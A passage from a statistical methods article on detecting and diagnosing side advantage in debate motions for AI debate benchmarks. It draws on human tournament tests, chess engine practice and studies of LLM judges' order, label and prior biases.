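shrunken estimate = weight × motion's own estimate + (1 − weight) × average

Suppose the average motion is balanced and τ is 0.5. The smartphone motion's weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.057), or 0.81, so its estimate falls from 0.49 to 0.40. The proposition's expected share between equals falls from 62% to 60%. The result depends on how much motions really differ:

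| Spread of true side advantages (τ) | Shrunken estimate | Proposition's share between equals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 56% | 48% to 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% | 49% to 69% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 61% | 50% to 72% |
| No shrinkage | 0.49 | 62% | 50% to 72% |

Shrinkage can change the order of motions. The motion with four double wins for the proposition and none for the opposition has an unshrunk estimate of 1.1, more than twice that of the smartphone motion. But its standard error is 0.75, so with τ at 0.5 the estimate shrinks to 0.34, below the smartphone motion's 0.40.

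The analyst can estimate τ from the motions. Estimates vary both because motions differ and because of chance, so subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates gives τ², the variance of the true side advantages. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.55 and a typical standard error of 0.24, τ is about √(0.55² − 0.24²), or 0.5. Both the average and τ should come from the whole set of motions. Those flagged in a first pass are unusually lopsided, so using only them would make τ too large.

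Chess programmers have a related method that works even when there is too little data on any single opening. They test engines by having them play each opening twice with colours reversed. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the test system for the Stockfish engine analyses the results of whole pairs, and compares them with what single games would predict to estimate the typical bias of the openings. For debates between equals, the equivalent calculation uses how often the same side wins both debates of a pair:

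chance that the same side wins both = ½ + ½ (2p − 1)²

Suppose each pair of debaters argues a motion twice, swapping sides the second time. If all motions were balanced, the same side would win both debates in 50% of pairs. If it happened in 58%, the typical motion would be about as lopsided as one that gives one side a 70% chance of winning. A benchmark with two or three pairs per motion could compute this figure for the whole set, but the figure wouldn't show which motions were lopsided. Differences in skill between debaters lower the share of pairs in which the same side wins twice, which makes the set look fairer than it is.

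In a regression, shrinkage means giving the motion deviations a normal prior distribution centred on zero. The debaters' skills can also have priors. Glickman fitted models to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open and found that the fit was much better when each player's prior was centred on their pre-tournament rating. A debate analyst could similarly centre each debater's prior on its rating from a public leaderboard.

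### Uncertainty by resampling whole pairs

The formula for the standard error works for one motion and simple counts, but resampling is easier for a regression with judge terms and shrinkage. The analyst draws 40 pairs at random, with replacement, from the motion's 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst does the same for every other motion, then refits the model and records each motion's side advantage. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of each motion's estimates as its interval.

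The draws should keep both debates of a pair together. In *Error margins via resampling (jackknifing)*, Laskos found that error estimates based on pairs of chess engine games agreed with resampling. For unbalanced openings, the variance was smaller than the single-game figure by a factor of 2 to 2.5, because a biased opening tends to give each engine one win and so the pair's total hardly changes. The effect of pairing can be much smaller for the proposition's win rate than for the engines' scores. In the 40-pair example, the standard error is 5.5 points by pairs and 5.4 by single debates.

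Resampling pairs still understates the uncertainty if the pairs depend on each other. If ten pairings of models each argued four of the 40 swapped pairs, the analyst should resample whole pairings instead. Zilinskas and colleagues had a similar concern, because one person may cast many votes and their data don't identify users. As a partial check, they resampled whole calendar weeks, which widened the interval for bold text from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. Resampling weeks doesn't measure how much one person's votes depend on each other.

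With only ten pairs in the same proportions as the example, about 20% of the resamples would contain no double win for the opposition, which would make the skill-free estimate infinite. Applying shrinkage inside every resample avoids that. Resampling also can't make up for having few judges.

### When the advantage depends on who argues or judges

So far each motion has had a single side advantage, but a motion may favour the proposition only when certain models argue it or certain judges decide. Suppose that in self-play the proposition's log-odds of winning are 1.5 for model A and −0.5 for models B and C. If each debater's strength depends only on the side it argues, a pairing's side advantage is the average of its two members' self-play log-odds. This is 0.5 when A meets B or C, and −0.5 when B meets C. The average over the three pairings is 0.17, which is close to balanced, although each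 pairing favours one side by 0.5.

Debaters' beliefs may be one source of such differences, since Carro and colleagues found that models had an advantage when they argued for what they believed. That advantage will look like a property of the motion if all the models share the belief, but will differ between debaters if they disagree.

A side advantage can also grow with skill. Glickman's chess model lets the benefit of playing White depend on the players' average strength. When two players are evenly matched, White wins 54.5% of the games that aren't drawn if both are average and 55.4% if both are strong. The 95% interval for the parameter that controls this difference runs from 0.000 to 0.074, so there may be almost no effect. Stronger debaters might likewise gain more from an easy side, or they might be better at winning from a hard one. An analyst can test for either pattern by adding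 a term to the model that multiplies side by the pair's average skill.

The most flexible approach gives every debater its own number for every motion. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) does something similar for recommendation algorithms, whose strengths can depend on the features of a dataset. Its model tends to overfit without a penalty, so the paper adds one that pulls the algorithms' numbers towards each other. Debates need such a penalty even more, because ten debaters and 100 motions would require 1,000 numbers, and few studies have enough debates to estimate that many without a strong penalty.

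An average across judges can also hide disagreement about which side a motion favors. A motion with a side advantage of 1 before one judge and −1 before another would average 0, despite being lopsided before both. In the Compar:IA data, an average across types of request hid a similar split. Code blocks went with 0.8% higher odds of winning overall, but 13.1% higher odds for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests.

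Split votes are a warning sign of this. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the AI jury split on 80% of debates about limits on social media shareholding, compared with 50% of those about space regulation. Single-judge studies, such as the one by Carro and colleagues, can't detect the problem.

Differences between judges are hard to establish. Suppose two judges each decided 20 of the 40 smartphone pairs. Before judge X, the proposition won both debates in ten pairs and the opposition won both in two. Before judge Y, the proposition won both in six pairs and the opposition in four. The estimated side advantage is 0.80 for X and 0.20 for Y, or a 69% and 55% chance of winning for the proposition. The difference of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.50, so chance could easily explain why the motion looks lopsided before X and nearly fair before Y. Having both judges read the same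 debates would make the comparison more precise with little extra work.

The existing results also allow a quick check of whether the side advantage is the same in every pair. If it is, the number of pairs with a double winner should be at least about 2 × √(16 × 6), or 19.6, and higher if the debaters differ in skill. The example has 18, which is well within chance. A much lower count would suggest that some pairs favoured the proposition and others the opposition. A normal count does not rule this out, because differences in skill raise the count and can hide the variation.

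When a motion's side advantage varies between combinations of debaters and judge, what to report depends on who will use the motion. If one fixed judge will decide the real debates, the report should give the estimate for that judge. If other people will use the motion set with other models, it should give both the average and the spread. Suppose the smartphone motion's side advantage varied between combinations with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval for the average would still be about 50% to 72%, but with a new combination, the proposition's share of wins between equally skilled debaters could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 83%.

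A useful entry for the motion would give the three pair counts (18, 16 and 6), the estimate of 0.49 with its interval, the shrunken estimate of 0.40, and the debaters, judges and speaking order used. Readers could then redo the calculation from the counts or add results from their own debates.

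## Deciding whether a motion is lopsided

Almost no motion has an estimated side advantage of exactly zero, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which motions are too uneven. Organisers of human debate tournaments face the same problem, usually with 10 to 30 debates per motion, and many publish their results.

### The chi-squared test in human tournaments

Many tournaments run on Tabbycat, a program that pairs teams, records results and tests every motion for balance. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* set out the test. It starts from the assumption that both sides win equally often and measures how far the results depart from that. With W proposition wins and L opposition wins, the chi-squared statistic is:

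chi-squared = (W − L)² / (W + L)

A balanced motion's χ² statistic has a 10% chance of exceeding 2.71, a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84, a 1% chance of exceeding 6.63 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 10.83, according to *Critical values for χ²-distribution*. Statisticians normally choose one of these levels in advance. Tabbycat instead finds the strictest level the result passes and uses it to label the motion. Its documentation calls this method "a little off-book".

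Anyone can check the labels by hand. The results in the table come from tournaments' *Motion Statistics* pages: the 2–13 result from one tournament, the 7–25 result from a 2025 tournament at Penn, and the others from the 2025 World Schools Debating Championships.

| Proposition wins | Opposition wins | Chi-squared | Tabbycat's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | 10.1 | imbalanced at 1% level |
| 2 | 13 | 8.1 | imbalanced at 1% level |
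| 9 | 20 | 4.2 | imbalanced at 5% level |
| 19 | 10 | 2.8 | imbalanced at 10% level |
| 10 | 18 | 2.3 | imbalanced at 50% level |
| 15 | 14 | 0.03 | probably balanced |

The "50% level" label is very weak evidence that a motion is lopsided. It covers every result that is too uneven for "probably balanced" but not uneven enough for the 10% level. A balanced motion gets this label 48% of the time with 28 debates and 32% of the time with 29. Four of the eight preliminary motions at the World Schools championships had it, which is about what eight balanced motions would produce. The chi-squared values of all eight add up to 12.7, a total that eight balanced motions would reach about 12% of the time. The label doesn't show that a motion is balanced either. If the proposition wins 10 of 28 debates, for example, the 95% interval for its true share of wins runs from 21% to 54%.

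On the published pages, motions with fewer than ten debates are labelled "balance inconclusive", even if the split is 7–1. The formula is still rough for motions with just over ten debates. At the 2016 Australs, a university championship, a motion on secondary strikes split 9–2, and the *Motion Statistics* page labels it "imbalanced at 5% level". But 11 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 6.5% of the time. Calculating this exact binomial probability is safer when counts are small.

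Tabbycat sensibly limits its verdicts to one tournament and one draw, since the same motion can produce different results in another round. The page with the 2–13 result, for a motion regretting the eastern enlargement of the European Union, also lists that motion for the previous round, with a result of 9–6. Two rounds of 15 debates would differ that much by chance only about 2% of the time. Unless the listing is a clerical error, something other than the motion probably changed, such as the teams on each side or what they had learned from the first round. The 2025 Oldham Cup's *Motion Statistics* page lists a motion on a standing UN army for two successive rounds, but the result changed only from 14–11 to 12–13.

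### Tests for four-team debates

In British Parliamentary debating, two teams argue on each side and the judges rank all four, awarding 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. In 2012 a debating blogger proposed a likelihood-ratio test for this format. It treats a motion as fair if each of the four positions has a 25% chance of coming first. If N is the number of rooms and b is the share of them in which a given position came first, the usual form of the statistic adds up one term for each position:

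z = 2N × sum of b × ln( b / 0.25 )

For a fair motion, z exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time. Suppose the four positions came first in 2, 8, 3 and 7 of 20 rooms. Then z is 5.5, which is too low to call the motion lopsided at the 5% level, even though the counts look very uneven.

The blogger cautions that the test isn't valid for much fewer than 20 rooms, that it will reject one fair motion in 20, and that it assumes strong teams are equally likely to land in any position. The blogger also notes that the test finds more unfair motions at large tournaments because they supply more data, not because their organisers choose worse motions.

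*A better fairness test* (2012), by the same author, identified two more faults in the test. It counts only first-place finishes, and it can reject a motion because one position's results vary less than the others', as debaters believe the opening government team's do. The paper's replacement calls a motion fair if a team in any position can expect 1.5 points. It compares the average points for three positions with 1.5, allowing for how much the points vary and how they are correlated across positions. The fourth average follows from the other three because the points in a room always total six.

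*Motion Fairness Analysis for Huber Debates 2012* (2012) applies the new test to a tournament with 20 rooms and six motions. Four motions passed, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.73. A p-value is the chance that a fair motion would give a result at least as uneven. A motion that juries shouldn't convict criminals who act in the public interest failed, with a p-value of about 1 in 80 million. Opening government teams averaged 0.75 points on that motion, and closing opposition teams averaged 2.35. A motion on defriending people with offensive political views also failed, with a p-value of about 1 in 35,000.

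Those two figures are too extreme because the formula treats 20 rooms as a large sample. With Hotelling's T² test, the standard correction, they become about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 370, so both motions still fail.

Testing by position can reveal an imbalance that a comparison of the two sides misses. On a housing motion at the 2023 world universities championship, the side averages on the *Motion Statistics* page are fairly close, at 1.57 points for government teams and 1.43 for opposition teams, but opening government teams averaged 1.91 and closing government teams 1.23. If every ranking were equally likely, 64 debates would produce position averages this uneven only about 2% of the time.

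### Vetoes as a forecast

Some tournaments offer three motions in each round and let each team veto one. Tabbycat applies its test to the vetoes as well, on the assumption that teams veto the motion that looks worst from their side. If opposition teams veto a motion far more often than proposition teams do, debaters expect that motion to favour the proposition.

Teams' expectations of a motion can differ greatly from its results. At the 2014 Australs, 18 opposition teams and no proposition team vetoed a motion against paying ransoms to Boko Haram, so the *Motion Statistics* page labels the vetoes "imbalanced at 0.1% level". Yet the opposition won 10 of the 18 debates on it. The vetoes may explain this, since opposition teams that feared the motion vetoed it and those that argued it may have been the ones with a good case. Vetoes can therefore make the results look more balanced than the motion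 is.

The preliminary motions at three tournaments give a rough idea of how well vetoes predict results. Excluding ties, the side that the vetoes favoured won more debates on 11 of 21 motions at the 2014 Australs, 15 of 23 at the 2016 Australs, and 12 of 14 on the *Motion Statistics* page of a 2026 tournament in Diliman. The total, 38 of 58, is better than chance but not nearly good enough for vetoes to replace debates. An analyst could also ask a model to choose which side of a motion to argue, and should treat its choice as the same kind of forecast.

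### Carrying the tests over to AI debates

Researchers already use tests like these on AI debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al.) compares the second speaker's wins with the results of 290 fair coin tosses, which would average 145 wins. The paper gives the chance of exactly 160 wins as about 1%, but a test should use the chance of 160 or more, which is about 4%.

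To test side advantage, the analyst can apply the same idea to swapped pairs and count only those in which one side won both debates. On a balanced motion, the proposition and the opposition are equally likely to be that side, however unequal the debaters are. For the smartphone motion, the counts were 16 and 6:

chi-squared = (16 − 6)² / (16 + 6) = 4.5

The p-value is 3.3% by this formula but 5.2% by the exact binomial calculation. The choice of method determines whether the motion passes at the 5% level, so the decision shouldn't rest on that threshold alone.

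A few pairs of debates with sides swapped aren't enough to judge whether any motion is lopsided. In one experiment in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), two AI debaters argued each of seven motions twice, swapping sides. The opposition won both debates on three motions, and the proposition won both on one. If all seven motions were balanced and the debaters equal, the same side would still win both debates on about half of the motions by chance.

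AI debates are also less independent than debates between many different teams, which makes chi-squared too large. Dividing it by the factor from the Kish formula, 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, corrects this, where k is now the number of debates per combination of debaters and judge, and ρ is the correlation between two debates from the same combination. Suppose the proposition wins 112 of 190 debates spread evenly over 19 combinations, and ρ is 0.17. Chi-squared is 6.1, with a p-value of 1.4%. The factor is 2.5, so the corrected chi-squared is 2.4 and the p-value rises to 12%.

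If the correlation is unknown, the analyst can use a shuffling test instead. For each combination, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to swap all the proposition's wins with all the opposition's. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that are at least as uneven as the real results. The test needs at least six combinations, because with five the p-value cannot fall below 6.25%. The test still understates the uncertainty if the same models appear in many combinations.

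### Showing that a motion is balanced

A motion that passes these tests may be balanced, or it may have had too few debates for an imbalance to show. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reporting such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in science. If the analyst first decides how large a side advantage would matter, a test can show that the advantage is smaller than that, though not that it is exactly zero.

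*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure called two one-sided tests. Suppose the analyst will accept a motion if the proposition's true win rate against an equal opponent is between 40% and 60%, or −0.4 to 0.4 in log-odds. One test checks whether the data rule out a win rate of 40% or less, and the other checks whether they rule out 60% or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the motion counts as balanced. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the accepted range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

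By this standard, Tabbycat's "probably balanced" label falls far short of proof. The 15–14 motion has a 90% interval from about 36% to 67%. A motion needs at least 68 independent debates to pass, even if the results split evenly. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 210 debates if it is perfectly balanced and about 610 if its true split is 55:45.

A motion can also be measurably uneven and still pass. If the proposition won 540 of 1,000 independent debates, chi-squared would be 6.4, enough for "imbalanced at 2% level" on Tabbycat's scale. But the 90% interval for its win rate would run from 51% to 57%, well inside the band.

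How wide the band should be depends on how the motions will be used. If every pair of debaters swaps sides, 40–60% is narrow enough for ranking. When one debater is better by 0.5 in log-odds, the chance that each wins once is 47% on a balanced motion and 49% on a 60:40 one. If debaters argue each motion once, from one side, a 60:40 motion gives one of them an advantage worth 70 Elo points, so the band should be narrower. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis set the limits at the smallest effect their budget lets them detect. Tomek and colleagues ask authors to state the limits prominently and justify them. The analyst should also choose the limits before seeing the results, because it is easy to widen the band afterwards to include a favourite motion.

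A motion can be balanced without being good. The Huber analysis raises the question of whether better teams reliably win on a motion, or whether the two sides win equally often only because the outcome is random.

### Testing hundreds of motions at once

If all 683 motions in the LLM Debate Benchmark were balanced and each had enough debates to test, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 34 of them as lopsided. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a motion would need a p-value below 0.007% to be flagged. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses most of the lopsided motions.

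False-discovery control is a better compromise. It limits the share of flagged motions that are balanced, and not the chance of flagging even one. The most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

1. Choose the share of false flags to allow, such as q = 10%.
2. Sort the m motions by p-value, smallest first.
3. Compare the first p-value with q/m, the second with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
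4. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that motion and every motion above it.

As an illustration, suppose 583 of the 683 motions are balanced, 100 have a side advantage of 1 in one direction or the other, and each has 35 independent debates. The normal approximation gives these averages:

| Method | Lopsided motions flagged | Balanced motions flagged | Share of flags that are false |
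|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each motion | 81 | 29 | 26% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| Bonferroni, 5% overall | 8 | almost none | under 1% |

The procedure flags no motions in the World Schools results. The smallest p-value, for the 9–20 motion, is 4.1%, which is above its limit of 1.25% (10% / 8). In the Huber Debates results, the procedure flags the same two motions as before, even with the corrected p-values.

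The same problem affects motions that pass as balanced. If 100 motions had a true split of exactly 60:40, up to about five would pass the equivalence test by chance. An analyst who wants a clean set of balanced motions should also run the procedure on the equivalence p-values, using the larger of each motion's two p-values.

Motions that share debaters and judges also have related p-values. The procedure still works in the common case where these p-values tend to rise and fall together. A stricter version works under any kind of dependence, but with 683 motions it divides every limit by about seven.

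### Why flagged motions look fairer the second time

Flagged motions usually look less lopsided when the analyst runs new debates on them, even if the motions haven't changed. This is regression to the mean. A motion can be flagged because one side has a true advantage, because that side got lucky in those particular debates, or both, and the luck doesn't carry over to new debates.

The two-pass plan described earlier shows how large the effect can be. It starts with 80 balanced motions and 20 with a side advantage of 1, and flags any motion on which one side wins at least 13 of 20 debates. On the roughly 21 balanced motions flagged, the side that led the first pass wins an average of 68% of the first-pass debates and 50% of the new ones. On the roughly 17 lopsided motions flagged, that side's average falls only from 76% to 73%. Across all flagged motions, it falls from 72% to 60%.

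Deciding whether a motion is lopsided therefore requires new debates, as the final estimate does. Judging the old transcripts again isn't enough, because any lucky arguments are still in the text. Anyone who rewords the flagged motions before running them again can also mistake the drop for an effect of the rewording, since 72% would fall to 60% even if the new wording made no difference.

### A rule with three outcomes

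After the fresh debates, the analyst calculates the 90% interval for the proposition's share of wins between equals and compares it with the tolerance band:

- **Balanced:** the whole interval lies between 40% and 60%.
- **Lopsided:** the whole interval lies above 60% or below 40%.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes 40% or 60%.

After 180 independent debates between equally skilled debaters, a motion is balanced if the proposition wins 84 to 96, and lopsided if it wins at least 119 or at most 61. Any other result is inconclusive.

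| Proposition's true share of wins | Balanced | Undecided | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 55% | 34% | 65% | under 1% |
| 60% | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| 65% | under 1% | 59% | 41% |
| 70% | 0% | 11% | 89% |

When debates depend on each other, the interval should come from resampling whole pairings of debaters, which makes it wider and leaves more motions undecided. When hundreds of motions are tested, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits should replace the fixed 5% level, and each claim that a motion is lopsided should be tested against the edge of the band.

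The smartphone motion is undecided. Its 90% interval runs from 52% to 71%, so the proposition probably has an advantage, but the 40 pairs aren't enough to tell whether it is large enough to matter. More debates would probably settle the question if the true share is 52% or 70%. If it is close to 60%, the motion could stay undecided after thousands of debates, so the plan needs a maximum number. The plan can also allow one extension for undecided motions, provided the analyst uses 95% intervals both before and after it, because checking twice raises the chance of a wrong verdict.

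## Finding where the advantage comes from

Once new debates confirm that a motion is lopsided, the analyst needs to know why, because each cause needs a different fix. Rewording the motion does little if the judge favours whichever speech comes last. If the judge already dislikes smartphone bans, reversing the order of the speeches won't help much. Each test below changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

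| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | New debates needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the page | Show the judge the same speeches in reverse order | Verdicts follow the place | No |
| Speaking order | Let the other side open | Wins follow the opener or the closer | Yes |
| Role of the proposition | Debate the negated motion | The proposition keeps its advantage | Yes |
| Judge's prior | Ask for a verdict without a debate, then change judges | Judges with different priors disagree about the same transcripts | No |
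| Debaters' leanings | Ask each model what it believes, then compare pairs | The advantage changes with what the pair believes | Only if all the models agree |
| Strength of the arguments | Have people rate each side's arguments without knowing the results | The favoured side's arguments get better ratings | No |

New verdicts on old transcripts are much cheaper than new debates, so it makes sense to start with the tests that reuse transcripts.

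### Speaking order, page order and labels

Suppose the 80 smartphone debates were simultaneous, and the judge reads each one twice, once with the proposition's speeches first and once with the opposition's first. The winner changes in 14 debates. In 12 of those, the judge picks whichever side comes last, and in two, whichever comes first. A judge with no order preference would produce a split this uneven only about 1.3% of the time, so this judge probably favours the side it reads last. If the opposition always came last, some of its wins would be due to the reading order. Averaging the two readings removes the effect.

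The labels the judge sees for the two sides need a similar check. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-3.5 judged about 1,300 debates from debate.org under four sets of labels. Human audiences had given each side half of the wins in this sample, whether or not it spoke last, so a judge who agreed with them would show no closing advantage. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts. The closing advantage is half the difference between the proposition's log-odds of winning when it speaks last and when it doesn't, and the lean is the average of the two log-odds.

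| Labels (proposition/opposition) | Proposition wins when it closes | Proposition wins when the opposition closes | Closing advantage (log-odds) | Lean towards the proposition (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 61% | 33% | 0.56 | −0.13 |
| P/C | 62% | 29% | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| 1/−1 | 37% | 11% | 0.78 | −1.32 |
| Pro/Con | 65% | 37% | 0.57 | 0.03 |

GPT-3.5 favoured the closing side under every set of labels. Changing the labels from "Pro" and "Con" to "1" and "−1" also moved its lean from almost nothing to −1.32, equivalent to a 21% chance for the proposition. An analyst who used only "1" and "−1" could have concluded that the motions were badly lopsided.

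Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favoured whichever label came second in the question. When the researchers shuffled the labels and their positions, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the proposition, and they suggest this may be because it tends to agree with the statement under debate. GPT-4's remaining lean was less obvious. Both models are now old, but their biases show why an analyst should swap the labels as well as the speeches.

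Results for one judge don't carry over to another. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), speaking order affected accuracy more for GPT-4o than for Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Human judges can favour the first speaker, as in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues. The analyst should therefore repeat the order test with every judge on the panel.

Testing the effect of speaking order in a sequential debate requires new debates in which the other side opens. Order effects are probably similar across many motions, so pooling results across motions can give a more precise estimate. With 80 debates on one motion, the opener's win rate has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Pooling 20 debates on each of 100 motions reduces it to 1.1 points.

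The debaters should not choose their sides in this test. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker won far more than half of the sequential debates in five of the six model pairings. But the opening model had chosen its side, and the second speaker had to take the other one. The prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with the opener's, and models often responded by arguing for what that judge would believe, even though the real judge's instructions included no such views.

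Many openers therefore argued against their own beliefs, leaving the second speaker to defend the stance the opener actually held. If the judge shared that belief, some of the second speaker's advantage came from the stance. Having the last word probably helped too, but the design can't show how much. Assigning stances at random would have separated the two effects.

### Debating the negated motion

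With speaking order balanced, an advantage for the proposition can belong to its role or to the position it defends. The negated motion separates these. If the original is "Schools should ban smartphones", the negated motion is "Schools should not ban smartphones", and the proposition now argues against a ban:

side advantage on the original motion = role + position

side advantage on the negated motion = role − position

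Here "role" is the benefit of being the proposition, and "position" is the benefit of arguing for a ban. The role effect is half the sum of the two side advantages, and the position effect is half the difference. The smartphone motion's estimate of 0.49 could lead to very different conclusions:

| Original motion | Negated motion | Role | Position | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 | Arguing for a ban |
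| 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | Being the proposition |
| 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Some of each |

These numbers are illustrative. With 40 swapped pairs on each motion, both effects would have a standard error of about 0.17, so the first two patterns would be fairly clear. In the third row, neither effect would be clearly different from zero.

Reversing a motion can help show whether a judge rejected it because of an opinion on the subject or out of habit. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that model judges tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary tract infections. The judges may doubt that the juice works, or they may say no to any claim. On the motion "Cranberry juice does not help to prevent urinary tract infections", a judge who doubts the juice works would favour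 the proposition, while one who habitually rejects claims would favour the opposition again.

The test works only if negating the motion swaps what the two sides have to defend. It also can't show why a position is favoured, because the judge's prior, the debaters' leanings and the strength of the arguments all switch sides along with the position.

### Measuring the judge's prior

The simplest way to measure the judge's prior is to ask for a verdict without the transcript. The prompt should otherwise match the one used for real debates and offer the same two options, with each order used in some of the requests. Each request should start a new conversation so that earlier verdicts can't influence later ones.

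Asking the judge for its opinion in some other format can miss its prior. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models often called a question debatable when they answered directly, but they declared far fewer ties when they compared a case for each answer, even though the prompt allowed ties. When GPT-4o had to score replies that consisted only of "yes" or "no", it gave both very low marks, mostly because there was nothing to score, and this could be mistaken for neutrality.

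The analyst can use a no-debate verdict to estimate how much the debates shifted the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge picks the proposition 60% of the time without a transcript, which is 0.41 in log-odds. The side advantage with transcripts is 0.49, so the debates added only 0.08. If the judge had picked the proposition 30% of the time without a transcript, or −0.85 in log-odds, the debates would have added 1.34, and the judge's prior couldn't explain why the proposition wins.

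The Intelligence Squared debates, a series of public debates in the United States, choose a winner in a similar way. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains the most votes wins. A side that starts out popular has fewer votes left to gain, and measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

Carro and colleagues (2026) asked judges for a verdict and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. GPT-5.2, when given no instructions about what to believe, was right 84.9% of the time before the debate and 90.4% afterwards, so it already had most of its final accuracy before the debate began. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance (p = .068). Debates helped judges more when they began with low confidence, so the analyst should record how strongly a judge leans as well as which way.

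Agreement between the prior and the final verdicts is weak evidence that the prior caused them. A judge may lean towards a ban because the case for it is better, in which case a judge with no prior would also favour the ban. Giving the same transcripts to a different judge is a much better test.

Suppose judge X favours the ban without a debate and judge Y opposes it. Both read the same 80 transcripts and disagree about 18 of them. In 15 of those, X picks the proposition and Y the opposition, and in the other three they do the reverse. If their priors made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The arguments were identical, so the disagreement must come from the judges. It may come from tastes in style as well as from priors, but comparing several judges on several motions can separate the two, because a prior should push a judge towards different sides on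 different motions, in line with the judge's no-debate verdicts.

If every available judge leans the same way, the analyst can prompt some copies of one judge to start from the opposite belief. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used several techniques to give model judges a correct or an incorrect starting belief. An instructed belief may be easier to abandon than one acquired in training, so a null result wouldn't rule out the judge's natural prior as the source of the advantage.

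Radharapu and colleagues also changed judges and debaters independently. They concluded that a judge keeps its initial stance whichever models debate. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compared how often each judge declares a tie. A judge could call 20% of debates ties with every pair of debaters and still pick different winners each time. A table of which stance each judge chose on each question would show whether the conclusion holds.

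### Measuring what the debaters believe

Debaters can create a side advantage if most of them argue one position more convincingly. The analyst first needs to establish each model's own position. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and took the most common answer. They asked for a clear stance because models otherwise tend to avoid giving one. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed.

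Asking a model which side it would prefer to argue is quicker, but the prompt shouldn't describe the judge. The models rarely chose a stance that conflicted with their beliefs when the prompt left the judge out, but they did so far more often when it described a judge who disagreed with them. Their choice then reflected the judge more than the debater.

A model's forecast of its own chances is less useful. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, by Prasad and Nguyen, both debaters put their chance of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of debates. Models facing copies of themselves began with an average forecast of 64%, although the two copies' chances must average 50%. The difference between the two copies' forecasts might still show which side the model rates as easier, but the forecasts are too high to take literally.

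Once the analyst knows the beliefs, existing debates can show whether they matter. Suppose that arguing for what it believes adds b to a debater's log-odds of winning, and the motion's side advantage without this effect is s. Over a swapped pair, the skill gap cancels and the proposition's average log-odds are:

| What the two debaters believe | Proposition's average log-odds |
|---|---|
| Both favour the ban | s + b |
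| One favours it and one opposes it | s |
| Both oppose the ban | s − b |

If the three kinds of pair gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then b would be 0.4 and the motion would have a side advantage of 0.5 even without the debaters' leanings. Mixed pairs alone still give s, as long as both debaters benefit equally from arguing for what they believe. When every debater holds the same belief, the analyst needs a model that disagrees to separate b from s.

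Whether a debater believes its side can matter as much as a large difference in skill. In the sequential debates run by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had an overall Elo rating about 100 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. When both argued for what they believed, their ratings were nearly identical, so Claude's lower overall rating came largely from debates where it argued against its beliefs.

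A debater may also resist its side more openly, by refusing to argue for it, conceding points or drifting towards the opponent's position. Counting refusals and concessions on each side is an easy way to check for this. Radharapu and colleagues had another copy of the model check that the prepared answers kept to their assigned stance. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues required debaters to follow a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise say much the same thing in different words. If only one side's debaters concede, a stricter prompt may remove much of the advantage.

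### Comparing the arguments themselves

If the advantage remains after changing the judges, debaters and speaking order, the most likely explanation is that one side has better arguments. It is safer to look for direct evidence of this than to rely on ruling out other explanations, because the judges may all share a prior that favors that side.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate argument strength from style in 118 Intelligence Squared debates between people. Their statistical model treated each line of argument as strong or weak for each side. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, the model classed the risk of executing innocent people as strong for the side favoring abolition. The same subject didn't help the other side, even when its speakers used similar logical language.

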